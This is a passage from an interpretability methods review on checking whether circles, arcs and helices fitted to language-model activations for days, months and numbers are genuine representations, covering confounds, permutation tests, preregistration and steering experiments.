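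For example, if A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 1.2 apart instead of 2, the points form a triangle with an angle of 74 degrees at B, not a straight line. Similarly, a row of many points curves when the distance between points far apart in the row is less than the sum of the steps between them.

The order of points along a horseshoe is real, but the bend reflects only how similarity falls off with distance, so the second axis of the voting plot is not a second political dimension. Ecologists have found the same shape in data on ecological factors across Belgium, where the hidden order closely followed altitude, and in species counts around a lake, where the order was distance from the water. Positions along the arc can also be slightly off. In the voting data, the most extreme politicians were not quite at the tips.

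Even a random walk can produce an arc. The walk starts at any point in a space of many dimensions and reaches each new value by a step of length one in a random direction, so its path follows no formula. Yet with many steps, its first principal component is half a cosine wave and its second is a full one, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. These two components account for about 61% and 15% of the variance.

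The random walk also passes an easy hold-out test. With 100 values, the average of a missing value's two neighbours predicts it with an R² of about 0.97. A wider gap gives a better test. When 19 neighbouring values are missing instead of one, linear interpolation gives a squared error at the middle of the gap that is 10 times larger for the walk and more than 9,000 times larger for 100 numbers on a circle. Measuring the error at several gap widths, after subtracting the noise in the centroids, can therefore distinguish a smooth curve from a rough path with the same arc in its PCA plot.

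Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, similarly warn that a simple pattern in the directions of largest variance in recordings of brain activity may not be the right explanation of the data.

### Shapes that follow from word statistics

A model trained on language can be expected to represent nearby values similarly. Karkada and colleagues derived a circle for months and an open curve for years from word counts, and both shapes arise in the same way as the horseshoe. In their theory, the dot product of two word vectors equals a measure of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict, and this measure depends only on the time between the two months or years.

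The measure falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two words, which makes the curve rough. Over short times, the squared distance between the words grows in proportion to the time, as in a random walk, whereas on a smooth curve it would grow with the square of the time. This holds for word vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce all the counts. Vectors with fewer dimensions keep mainly the slow waves, so their curve is smoother.

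The circle formed by the months doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues removed every month-to-month entry from a co-occurrence table covering 25,000 words in English Wikipedia, then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest. They left out May, which is also a verb. The other months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often near some months than others, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

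Their explanation is that the season affects many words. Each seasonal word strengthens the waves that the season causes in the table. The months account for only 144 entries, so deleting those changes little.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the circle in an even simpler system. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each stretch of Wikipedia text and trained a small network to compress this list into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it. The network's vectors for the twelve months formed a ring. PCA on the raw word occurrences, with no network involved, also produced a ring.

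The ring helps this network compress text, not do calendar arithmetic. "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, so the presence of one helps the network rebuild the other, and sharing directions saves space. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the month vectors moved towards right angles and the ring disappeared, but the Roman numerals stayed in order. Penalising large weights during training favoured shared directions. The same text can therefore produce a ring or not, depending on how much the network has to compress.

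### Real and predictive, but not necessarily used

These results suggest that a curve that passes a hold-out test is a real property of the activations, with a known cause, and can predict where a missing value falls. But the network does not necessarily use the curve to compute anything. For example, a circle fitted to the compression network's representations of eleven months, in the plane of the first two components, might well predict where the twelfth falls, although the network never adds months or answers questions about dates.

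Prieto and colleagues contrast this with networks that do use the coordinate. They trained one to judge the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair occurred only once in the data, so differences in how often cities appeared together couldn't have produced a map. A linear probe trained on some of the cities still predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

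They then removed parts of the city vectors. When they kept only the coordinate directions and replaced the rest, over 90% of the dimensions, with their mean, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only the coordinate directions, it fell to 22%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants. They got similar results with a circle in a network trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Its accuracy was 94% with only the circle's directions and 3% without them.

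Co-occurrence can't explain the geometry in these small networks, because their training data contains none. The same argument doesn't work for months in a language model, because months co-occur by season in the training text and the model also answers questions about dates. Either cause would produce a circle, and the model could have learned the circle from the text and then used it to answer those questions.

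Bhalla and colleagues argue that their curves are more than artefacts, because the model's output changes smoothly when they move an activation between centroids, such as those for Wednesday and Thursday. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to activations at the time expression in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Noise in the fitted subspace lowered the model's accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while equal noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Both results show that later layers use information in the directions tested, but both could occur without a curve. Noise would also damage a lookup table stored in the same directions, and outputs can change smoothly along a straight line between two centroids.

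### A procedure for checking a fit

The following steps deal with free coefficients, searching and smoothness in turn:

1. Before looking at the data for the final test, write down the model, layer, token position, feature group, shape, spacing, held-out values, score and pass mark. If the study will search over some of these, write down the full list of options instead.
2. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and keep the best score.
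3. Reorder the values, run the whole procedure again, including every selection step, and keep the best score. Repeat for many orders.
4. Compare the shape's held-out error with that of a smooth curve of equal flexibility.
5. Repeat the test once, with all choices fixed, on a model or layer that played no part in them.

In step 3, the researcher should reorder values, not individual prompts. For example, the researcher might relabel every Wednesday prompt as Saturday, so that the seven groups stay intact and only their order changes. Shuffling prompts one by one would mix the days and pull all the centroids towards the same point, and almost any real data would do better than data shuffled that way.

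The p-value is the share of orders, counting the real one, whose best score is at least as good as the real order's. For the seven days of the week, a researcher can try all 360 orders, which takes just under a million small regressions even with the nested cross-validation for 32 layers and two shapes. For the twelve months of the year, a random sample of 999 orders is enough to allow a p-value as low as 0.001.

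Repeating the selection makes the p-value account for the search. Suppose the score is whether some plane shows the chosen order, and the search covers 1,000 random planes. About 338 of the 360 weekday orders will then appear in at least one plane, so finding calendar order among them gives a p-value of about 0.94. Another correction multiplies the single-plane chance by the number of planes, but for weekdays the corrected p-value reaches 5% after only 18 planes.

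The reordered runs are also the right baseline for the angle error. If the centroids are a lookup table, these runs must give the lookup table's error of 180 degrees, and comparing the real result with the 90 degrees of random guessing would be misleading. A quick check is to run the code on seven vectors at right angles to each other and confirm that the error is 180 degrees.

Passing step 3 shows that the order matters, but smooth similarity alone would ensure that, so claiming a particular shape also requires step 4. When the concept is the year, for example, a semicircle and a quadratic curve each have three vectors. If they predict missing decades equally well, the data support only a smooth arc. For a closed concept, the circle can be compared with a periodic smoothing spline whose penalty is set to give about the same number of effective coefficients.

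Shapes that contradict simple smoothness are easier to confirm. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has a circle for the last digit, which similarity between neighbouring numbers wouldn't produce. The helix clearly outperformed a degree-nine polynomial in their steering test, so there is good evidence that a smooth curve isn't the whole explanation. The circles could still come from patterns in how people write numbers.

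For step 5, a model from another family is a better choice than a neighbouring layer, because each layer adds to the same residual stream and much of the activation is carried over. If the order of the days were random in the second model, a plane fixed in advance would show them in calendar order only once in 360 times. Finding that order would confirm that the first result wasn't a lucky find, but it wouldn't rule out word statistics as the cause, since both models probably learned from similar text.

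### A preregistered test with a reversed result

Preregistration means writing choices down before the data are available. It is still rare in work on activation geometry, but *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) is an example. Holonomy here is a measure of local curvature. To compute it, a researcher carries a pair of reference directions around a small loop in activation space, measures how far the pair has rotated on its return, and divides that rotation by the loop's area.

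Richards predicted more rotation in planes built from two active SAE features than in planes built from one active and one inactive feature. He fixed the hypotheses, analysis and sample size in advance, and decided that the prediction would succeed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay above 25%. He revised the plan once before the experiment because he had estimated the expected variance at the wrong point in the network. He estimated it again on activations reserved for planning and recalculated the sample size.

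The experiment used 390 activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and measured the effect on the next layer. The planes with two active features had about 26% less rotation. On a logarithmic scale, the difference was −0.294, with a confidence interval from −0.440 to −0.149.

Richards reports that the written prediction failed. Without it, he could easily have presented the same numbers as a success by arguing that meaningful directions lie in flatter regions. He leaves the cause of the failure open, but some checks he made afterwards point to a problem with the measurement. Differences in how much the loop distorted the reference directions, beyond rotating them, accounted for about 40% of the variation in the result. He reports these checks separately, and they don't change the conclusion that the prediction failed.

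The preregistered design still had weaknesses. Richards chose the strongest usable pair of active features for each activation, so, as he acknowledges, the comparison mixes meaning with strength of activation. One planned check also proved impossible because it needed a stable estimate of how activations vary across 2,304 dimensions, and 390 activations span at most 389 dimensions around their mean. He had named a simpler distance measure as the substitute in advance, so he didn't have to choose one after seeing the result.

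## Ruling out shared words and tokens

A prompt expresses a concept value in words, such as "Wednesday" or "47". The network may encode how a word is spelled, how common it is or which words accompany it. If such a property varies regularly with the value, a curve can place a held-out value correctly even if the network doesn't represent the quantity. This is called a lexical confound. Reordering the values doesn't expose it, because a confound that varies with calendar order fits that order better than others, just as a real coordinate does.

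### How wording can put values in order

Neighbouring numbers and years share digits. Llama 3 has single tokens only for numbers up to 999, so it splits a year such as 1985 into "198" and "5". All years in the 1980s share their first token, and a network could group them by that token without representing time.

Shared digits can affect how similar a model rates two numbers even when each number is a single token. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, all of which are single tokens in these models. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with the number of single-character edits needed to turn one numeral into the other. On average, the logarithms alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings,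 the edits alone 21%, and the two together 73%. The share explained by edits fell to 16% when the prompt marked the numbers as integers and rose to 31% when it marked them as strings of text.

Token frequency is another possible confound. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, and if frequency falls as a power of a number's size, log frequency is linear in log size. A network that encoded only log frequency would then put the numbers on a line in order of size, with logarithmic spacing. Round numbers can help distinguish frequency from size. Since 100 is much more common than 99 or 101, a frequency direction would put it well away from both, while a size direction would put it between them.

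The length and spelling of names can vary with a concept's values by accident. English months have short names around May and long ones in autumn and winter. A single wave with a period of one year explains 77% of the variation in the number of letters, compared with an average of 18% for randomly ordered lengths. When each month is left out in turn, the wave predicts its length with an R² of 0.65. Spelling also groups neighbouring months, since September to December all end in "-ber". Length can supply only one axis of a ring, but that could still make a fitted ring look better than it is.

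Even a fixed template can require different words for different values. In "She is an 85-year-old", the article is "an" for every age in the eighties and only a few other ages, such as 8, 11 and 18. Because the article comes before the number, it affects the activation at the number and could help place a held-out 85 among the eighties. Ordinary text has stronger associations between words and values, such as "Black Friday" and "Ash Wednesday". Control phrases on another topic, such as the weather, can show how much of an effect comes from merely adding words.

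The last confound is the word the model is about to print. If the output directions for neighbouring days are similar, the activations can form a ring even if the model represents only the next word. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) looked for circles in Llama-3.1-8B while it answered questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At the final token, information about the answer appeared at layer 18, but circular probes didn't reliably find its circle until layers 22 to 25. A circle at that position may therefore partly reflect preparation for the output. Quantities with no word of their own, such as the number of characters in a line, avoid most of these problems.

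### Numbers encoded digit by digit

Shared digits matter most if a model encodes each digit separately. Levy and Geva (2024) suspected this in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* because of the mistakes Llama 3 8B made when adding several numbers. About 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. For example, if the correct answer was 833, the model was more likely to give 823 than 834.

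Researchers trained a separate circular probe for each decimal digit, using the activations at the last token of numbers up to 2,000. They fitted the probes to 1,800 of these numbers and tested them on the other 200, which were chosen at random. Averaged over layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. With digits in base 5, the figures were 67% and 72%, and other bases did much worse. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, was right at most about 1% of the time.

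The whole value may still have been present despite the last result. The single circle has to be accurate to 0.09 degrees, while 18 degrees is enough for a digit, and Kadlčík and colleagues later recovered nearly every number up to 999 with sinusoidal probes. But the digit circles seem to affect the output. Levy and Geva moved one digit's representation to the opposite side of its circle, which should, for example, turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and a close one in about half.

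A code of this kind makes 47 easy to predict when the fit includes 46 and 37. Suppose a number's centroid is the sum of a vector for its tens digit and a vector for its units digit:

φ(47) = t(4) + u(7)

Then

φ(46) + φ(37) − φ(36) = t(4) + u(6) + t(3) + u(7) − t(3) − u(6) = φ(47)

The prediction is exact even if the vectors for the ten digits are in no order. Such a code would also do well on the random fifth of the numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark held out.

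Shared digits also give a fitted shape some of this benefit. If both digits contribute equally and their vectors are in random order, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix would still explain about 44% of the variance between the centroids of 100 numbers, compared with 8% if every number had its own unrelated vector. The helix's terms with periods 2, 5 and 10 cover five of the nine independent patterns of variation across units digits, and its other terms cover roughly three of the nine across tens digits.

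A stricter test for 47 leaves out every number with a 4 in the tens place or a 7 in the units place. This removes 19 of the numbers from 0 to 99 and leaves 81. Similarly, a test for 1985 would leave out all the 1980s and every year ending in 5. An unordered table of digits has no vector for the missing digits, so it can't make the prediction.

A code that represents each digit on its own circle can still pass this test if the digits are in order, because 7 falls between 6 and 8. The tens digit provides another check. In a digit-wise code, the angle on the tens circle stays the same from 40 to 49 and jumps by 36 degrees at 50. On a circle with period 100, the angle changes by 3.6 degrees at every step, so 41 and 49 are about 29 degrees apart.

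Marjieh and colleagues constructed sets of three numbers that can also separate similarity in digits from similarity in value. For example, 331 differs from 231 by one digit, but it is much closer in value to 357. If 331 is held out, the researcher can check whether its predicted centroid lies nearer to the centroid for 231 or the one for 357, and do the same for its true centroid.

### Periodic patterns from number frequency

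Some of the periodic structure in number representations can come just from how often each number appears in text. In "Convergent Evolution", Fu and colleagues replaced each number from 0 to 999 with its frequency in the training text. Even without a network, the resulting sequence had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, probably because people write round numbers more often. The number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined had the same peaks.

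To find out what produces the peaks, they trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text that they had changed in different ways. They then trained linear classifiers to read each number's remainder after division by 10 from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the results were:

| Training text | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Score for the last digit |
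|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | 85.4 |
| At most one number in each sequence | yes | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped in from another text | yes | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | yes | about 0 |

The random draws destroy every link between a number and its context but preserve the frequencies, so the frequencies are enough to produce the peaks. A readable last digit also requires the context, and it depends on the architecture. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, trained on the same text as the transformer had a larger peak at period 10, but its score for the last digit was near chance.

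Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at some period is necessary but not sufficient for reading the remainder linearly. A simplified version of their counterexample represents each two-digit number by the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 7 have a higher average sum than numbers ending in 6, so the sequence has a peak at period 10. But 29, 38 and 47 all have the sum 11, so no classifier can tell their last digits apart.

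The periods can also come from the way people write numbers rather than from quantity. When the researchers trained transformers on six-digit addition in base 15, classifiers could recover remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. A peak at period 10 therefore doesn't establish a circle of last digits, but it is a reason to test for one with some last digits held out.

### Word vectors and letter counts as baselines

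A simple way to measure a lexical confound is to run the same test on the words alone. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) does this for the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark studied with linear probes. It uses static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it in text. Each name is represented by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name as a whole.

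On held-out names, these averages predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50–0.59 and the year of death of historical figures with an R² of 0.42–0.57. The Llama-2 activations did considerably better, but mostly by getting the country or century right. Every representation ordered items poorly within a country or century.

Part of the remaining advantage came from identifying which person or place a name refers to. When Barenholtz used vectors trained for individual Wikipedia entries, they matched Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death. This comparison covered only the names with such a vector, 89% of the places and 63% of the people.

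The baseline for a fitted curve is the same formula fitted to the word vectors, with the same values held out, and the two fits are compared by their held-out R². The token embeddings at layer 0 are a second baseline. In Pythia, 97% of the names have several tokens. For these names, the embedding at the last token represents only the final piece, so averaging the embeddings of all the tokens is fairer.

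A third baseline uses only spelling. For months, the researcher can fit the circle to the number of letters in each name and to indicators for shared endings. Success with these measures points to spelling. Standard word vectors such as GloVe are built without using a word's letters, so success with them points to patterns of word use instead.

The curve in the activations can be real even if the baseline is strong. Karkada and colleagues find that their predictions for word vectors carry over to larger language models, so a ring of months should appear in both the word vectors and the activations. But if the word vectors predict a held-out month as well as the activations do, the test gives no evidence that the network computed anything beyond associations between words. Static word vectors set only a lower bound on how well word associations can predict held-out values, because each vector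 mixes all the uses of a word.

### Changing the wording

A coordinate that doesn't depend on surface form should still work when the surface form changes. Levy and Geva report evidence that their digit probes, trained only on numerals, also work on numbers written as words. This rules out dependence on the numeral tokens, but not a digit-wise code, because "forty-seven" shares "forty" with "forty-six" and "seven" with "thirty-seven". French is a harder case because its word for 97, "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" (literally "four-twenty-ten-seven"), doesn't name the digit 9.

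Translation helps only if the month names in the new language don't follow the same pattern. In French, a yearly wave still explains 63% of the variation in the length of the names. Czech is a better choice because the wave explains only about 2%, and the names look nothing like the English ones, although "červen" (June) and "červenec" (July) resemble each other. A researcher could fit the circle to English prompts for every month except April, then use those eleven months to estimate the average shift from English to Czech activations. They could then apply that shift to the circle's prediction for April and check whether the result is close to the centroid for "duben" (April).

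Another option is to describe the value without naming it, as in "two days after Monday" for Wednesday. The other words can still identify the value, though, as "church" would in a description of Sunday. Barenholtz tested static word vectors on 709 stories about 12 emotions, written under instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Averages of the word vectors still separated each emotion from the others well, with an AUC of 0.84–0.88 on new topics (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

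Arithmetic descriptions can remove this problem completely. In the balanced weekday questions of Engels and colleagues, each answer occurs once with every starting day and once with every duration. The average word vector is therefore the same for all seven answers, so a baseline built on these averages can't distinguish them, and a ring of answer centroids can't come from the words of the questions alone.

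The model may represent something other than the value the prompt describes. Feucht and colleagues found that for prompts such as "six months after August", Llama-3.1-8B first adds the numbers (6 + 8, since August is month 8) and only later converts the sum into a month. When they copied the relevant part of the layer 18 activation for this prompt into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Sums of 9 and 21 both give September but were still distinct at this layer. A September centroid at layer 18 would therefore average two different states, and a circle of months might fit badly there even though the model later gives the right month.

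### Holding out values across text and images

Juan and colleagues gave Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions, as text or as images, that also don't include the value itself. Both 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 equal 52, for example, so the model can reach 52 without that number appearing in the prompt.

In each of the four conditions, distributed alignment search found 22 dimensions at layer 43 that control the answer. Copying the values along these dimensions from one problem into another changed the whole answer as intended in 69–86% of cases. When two conditions shared an operation but one used text and the other images, directly reusing one condition's dimensions in the other recovered only 53% of the effect. Applying a rotation and a single change of scale raised this to 91%, so the model arranges numbers similarly in both conditions but along different directions.

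They then removed the output directions for the next digit. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and its output vectors for the ten digits span nine dimensions after their mean is subtracted. Removing these nine dimensions left almost no control over the answer, with success rates below 1%, while removing nine random dimensions left success rates of 34–79%. To study what remained, they split each 22-dimensional subspace into nine dimensions that overlap with the digit outputs and 13 at right angles to them.

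Their retrieval test on unseen numbers used these 13 dimensions, with 80 results for fitting the alignment and 20 for testing it. They repeated the test in a second model, Ministral-3-14B, where the remaining subspace had 23 dimensions:

| Representation | Gemma, correct result nearest | Ministral, correct result nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace without digit outputs | 75.5% | 93.4% |
| Random subspaces of the same size, also without digit outputs | 38.3% | 72.3% |
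| Shuffled labels | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Chance is 5%. The shuffled labels show that the method can't match the conditions without the correct pairing of results. The random subspaces show that much of the information about numbers is spread widely through the activation, especially in Ministral, but the learned subspace does clearly better in both models.

This tests an alignment between conditions, not a fitted coordinate, because it starts from a measured centroid. It would give a perfect score even if the 100 results were random points in 13 dimensions, with no line, circle or helix, as long as the other condition contained the same points after a rotation. The earlier training that found the subspaces also used all 100 results.

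Another experiment comes closer to testing a coordinate. Juan and colleagues put the full 22-dimensional subspaces into a common frame, then fitted one rotation that moves each result to the next in text addition. For held-out results, the rotated centroid was closest to the correct next one in 65–70% of cases in all four conditions. The rotation became less accurate when they applied it repeatedly, and it still started from a measured centroid. The 22 dimensions also included the digit outputs.

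Removing the outputs for the current digit doesn't remove the digit that comes after it. Juan and colleagues took pairs of results with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the 13 dimensions. The first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to match the other number's in 77.6% of cases. When they took the nine output dimensions from 52 and the other 13 from 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6% of cases. A code with separate tens and units digits would produce the same hybrid.

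A similar arrangement also appeared when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt. With one prompt per value, the fitted alignment matched repeated numbers to arithmetic results 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% between the arithmetic conditions. The 13 dimensions may therefore represent the number the model is about to write, rather than a quantity independent of its digits.

To test a coordinate with the same data, a researcher could find the subspace again without the 19 results that have a 4 in the tens place or a 7 in the ones place, as 47 does. They could then fit a helix to the remaining text results, align text with images using only those results, and predict the image centroid for 47 from the number alone. For weekdays, the equivalent step is to remove the six dimensions that separate the output vectors of the seven day names before fitting the circle. This step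 uses the output vector for Wednesday but no Wednesday activations.

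## Testing values that lie between the named ones

Holding out Wednesday doesn't test whether the curve between Tuesday and Wednesday represents anything, since seven separate states arranged in a circle would also pass the test. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts a circle of months from word statistics alone, without requiring vectors for anything between two month names.

Gupta and colleagues use "continuous manifold assumption" to mean that every point on a fitted curve corresponds to a meaningful value. Before accepting it, they ask for evidence that some natural inputs produce activations on the arcs between the named values, and that an activation on an arc affects later layers as an intermediate value would. Most of the dispute so far concerns the weekday circle.

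### Early and late in the day

Engels and colleagues' first plots showed the days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases that combined each day with "very early" or "very late". They then projected the layer 30 activations onto the first two principal components of the activations for the day names. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

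If the circle works like a clock, the time of day should determine the size of the shift as well as its direction. If one turn takes a week, each hour covers 360/168, or about 2.1, degrees. With each day centred on noon, 6 am on Monday should be about 13 degrees before Monday's centroid and 11 pm about 24 degrees after it. Engels and colleagues showed plots but did not measure the angles or test phrases unrelated to time. Their result supports the predicted direction, but the shift could be too small for a clock, and an unrelated phrase might have moved the points just as far.

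### Smooth steering at a late layer

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the arcs by steering Llama-3.1-8B on their questions, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They used the periodic spline through the seven answer centroids at layer 28. For each pair of days, they marked 50 points along the spline from one centroid to the other. They substituted each point for the activation at the last token of 16 randomly chosen questions, ran the rest of the model, and averaged the probabilities of the seven days and of all other words across the questions. They did the same along the straight line between the two centroids.

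Along the spline, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle the unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single day. To measure the difference, they added up how far the steered outputs were from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs:

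| Concept | Along the spline | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight-line steering also overwrites the prompt's whole activation, while steering along the spline changes only 64 principal components. This should hardly matter for weekdays, because the activations for 49 questions span at most 48 dimensions around their mean, so the components capture all the variation between them. The activations for the 909 age questions can vary outside the 64 components, so part of the gap for ages may come from overwriting the rest of the activation.

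Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the curve of normal outputs, starting from the straight line. The path they found for weekdays bent towards the spline and matched it with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

This is good evidence that the spline is a better route than a straight line between distant days, but much weaker evidence about what lies between neighbouring days. The questions have only seven sensible answers, so a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday can at best split the probability between those two names. The split would look the same whether the point represented midnight, uncertainty about the day, or nothing. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire's shorter account of the same work, shows the activations as seven clusters in a circle, with the path running through them.

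### Clock times and the predicted hour

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of clock time in Llama-3.1-8B by combining 22 times with all seven days in sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" and reading the activation at the day token. The first principal component varied almost only with clock time, and the weekday circle lay in the second and third. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between the mean activations for different hours was outside the plane of the circle. The model therefore represents the time of day at this token, but in a direction nearly at right angles to the circle.

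The small part inside the plane agreed with what Engels and colleagues had seen, with early times shifting the angle towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. On a weekly clock, two times 21 hours apart should differ by 45 degrees wherever the centre of the day falls, but shifts of at most 6.30 degrees can't differ by more than 12.6 degrees. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far as the times did.

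A small shift could still carry information about the time, so Gupta and colleagues tested whether the model uses it. They chose sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the expected hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. They then moved the Wednesday activation along the ring, up to halfway towards the next or previous day. If the ring worked like a clock, this would change the expected hour by up to 12 hours, but it changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

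Moves of the same length in a random direction had almost no effect either (less than 0.03 hours). But moving the activation equally far off the ring, along the direction that separates late times from early ones, lowered the expected hour by 1.8 hours when the move was towards "early" and raised it by 1.1 hours when it was towards "late". This is stronger evidence than the weekday questions could give, for or against, because the model can answer with an intermediate time.

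### Steps at an early layer

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the steering along the ring at layer 2, at the day's token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Equal steps along the ring now had very unequal effects, with the output changing little near each day and quickly between days.

With Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, they found the same staircase when they steered the day's token at layer 2, but the change was smooth again when they steered the last token at layer 28. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Only a few of the model's 32 layers remain after layer 28 to turn the activation into a word, whereas nearly the whole network remains after layer 2 and can move an activation between two days towards one of them.

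To map the area around the ring, they computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of a later activation changes when an entry of the steered activation changes slightly. They compared its size between the days with its size at the days:

| Model | Overall sensitivity, between days ÷ at days | Sensitivity along the ring, between days ÷ at days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 |
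| Mistral-7B | 1.30 | 6.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 |

The figures for movement along the ring largely repeat the staircase result, since the steps are quick changes between the days. The overall figures add more, but they are small, and in GPT-2 XL there is practically no difference. The names of the days also account for part of the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues excluded them from the output probabilities, the seven peaks became weaker but did not disappear.

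They take low sensitivity as a sign that an activation resembles those the model normally produces, because earlier experiments found natural activations in such stable regions. They acknowledge that the cause of these regions is unclear and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations. A staircase alone also can't rule out a continuous coordinate. Nothing in "she missed her train" depends on the hour, so later layers could discard an hour encoded in the angle and keep only the day. The experiment with predicted hours resolves this ambiguity for the time of day.

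### Uncertainty and the invented midpoint

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent uncertainty about which of the two days is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The sentences covered every pair of days and ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other. The researchers read the activation at the final full stop, after the model had processed both days.

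When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, activations mostly kept the angle of one of them and moved towards the centre of the ring. The angle did not change gradually from one day to the other, as it would if uncertainty moved activations around the ring. At an even split, the mean radius was 21–27% smaller than at certainty, while the typical angular distance from the nearest day was about the same (0.19 and 0.22 days). When the sentence favoured the other day, 76–95% of activations had that day's angle. Five other ways of wording the uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

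The evidence is stronger for Monday and Wednesday than for Monday and Tuesday. If activations were spread evenly over the arc from Monday to Wednesday, they would average half a day from the nearer of the two, well above the observed distance. Between Monday and Tuesday, the average would be a quarter of a day, barely more than the observed distance. Gupta and colleagues note that the clusters for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly, so uncertainty between neighbours could still place some activations on the arc between them.

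Averages can make such clusters look like an intermediate value. Suppose that, for an even split between Monday and Wednesday, half the activations have Monday's angle and half have Wednesday's, all at the same radius. Their mean then has Tuesday's angle and 62% of that radius. A plot of only the mean would show what looks like a weak Tuesday activation, although no activation is near that point.

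The shorter radius fits the "intensity" direction that Engels and colleagues had noticed in their weekday group. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 70B represents uncertainty in a dimension separate from the angle. They asked the model to add up to 20 days, which makes it less sure of the answer, and grouped the centroids by the number of days added. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles made a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around the circle kept the days in order in the first three groups, with the probability more spread out in each successive group. But the groups also differ in the number being added, so the second dimension may represent that number as well as the uncertainty.

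### Occupied arcs in ordinary text

Neither time of day nor uncertainty filled the arcs, but another part of the context might. Gupta and colleagues looked for one that did in their matched web excerpts. Subtracting the mean of an excerpt's seven versions removes any shift they share, but it would leave a rotation in place, because rotating the ring moves each day in a different direction.

After the subtraction, the activations formed seven clusters, each in line with its own day. The remaining scatter was 0.23 ring radii, and the midpoint between two neighbouring days is about 0.45 radii from each. If the scatter is normally distributed and equal in both directions of the plane, fewer than 1% of the activations lie past a midpoint.

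### A procedure for intermediate values

The weekday experiments suggest the following test for any fitted curve:

1. Find inputs whose meaning places them between two named values, such as "11 pm on Monday".
2. Fit the curve to the named values only, and write down the coordinate of each intermediate input before looking at its activation.
3. Add unrelated modifiers with the same number of tokens, such as "very rainy". A shift counts as evidence only if it is larger than theirs or follows the predicted order more closely.
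4. Use every named value in every context, and subtract the mean for each context.
5. Plot the coordinates of individual activations. An intermediate value gives one peak at the predicted coordinate, whereas a mixture of two named values gives a peak at each.
6. Move activations along the curve at an early layer and measure an output that the intermediate value should change. Compare the effect with that of an equally long move off the curve.

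The second step matters because a shift in the right direction is easy to obtain. Without a predicted size to compare it with, the 6.30-degree shift would have looked like support for the clock.

### Ages, temperatures, colours and dates

Gupta and colleagues studied a single concept, and they note that a concept with only seven values may be especially likely to form separate states. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. Ages, temperatures, colours and dates allow a fairer test because a researcher can write inputs for many intermediate values. Holding out one of these values can test both predictions at once. If the fit uses the ages 20, 30, 40 and 50, then 35 is both a missing value and a point between two fitted ones, although a model that encodes each digit separately could also place 35 correctly.

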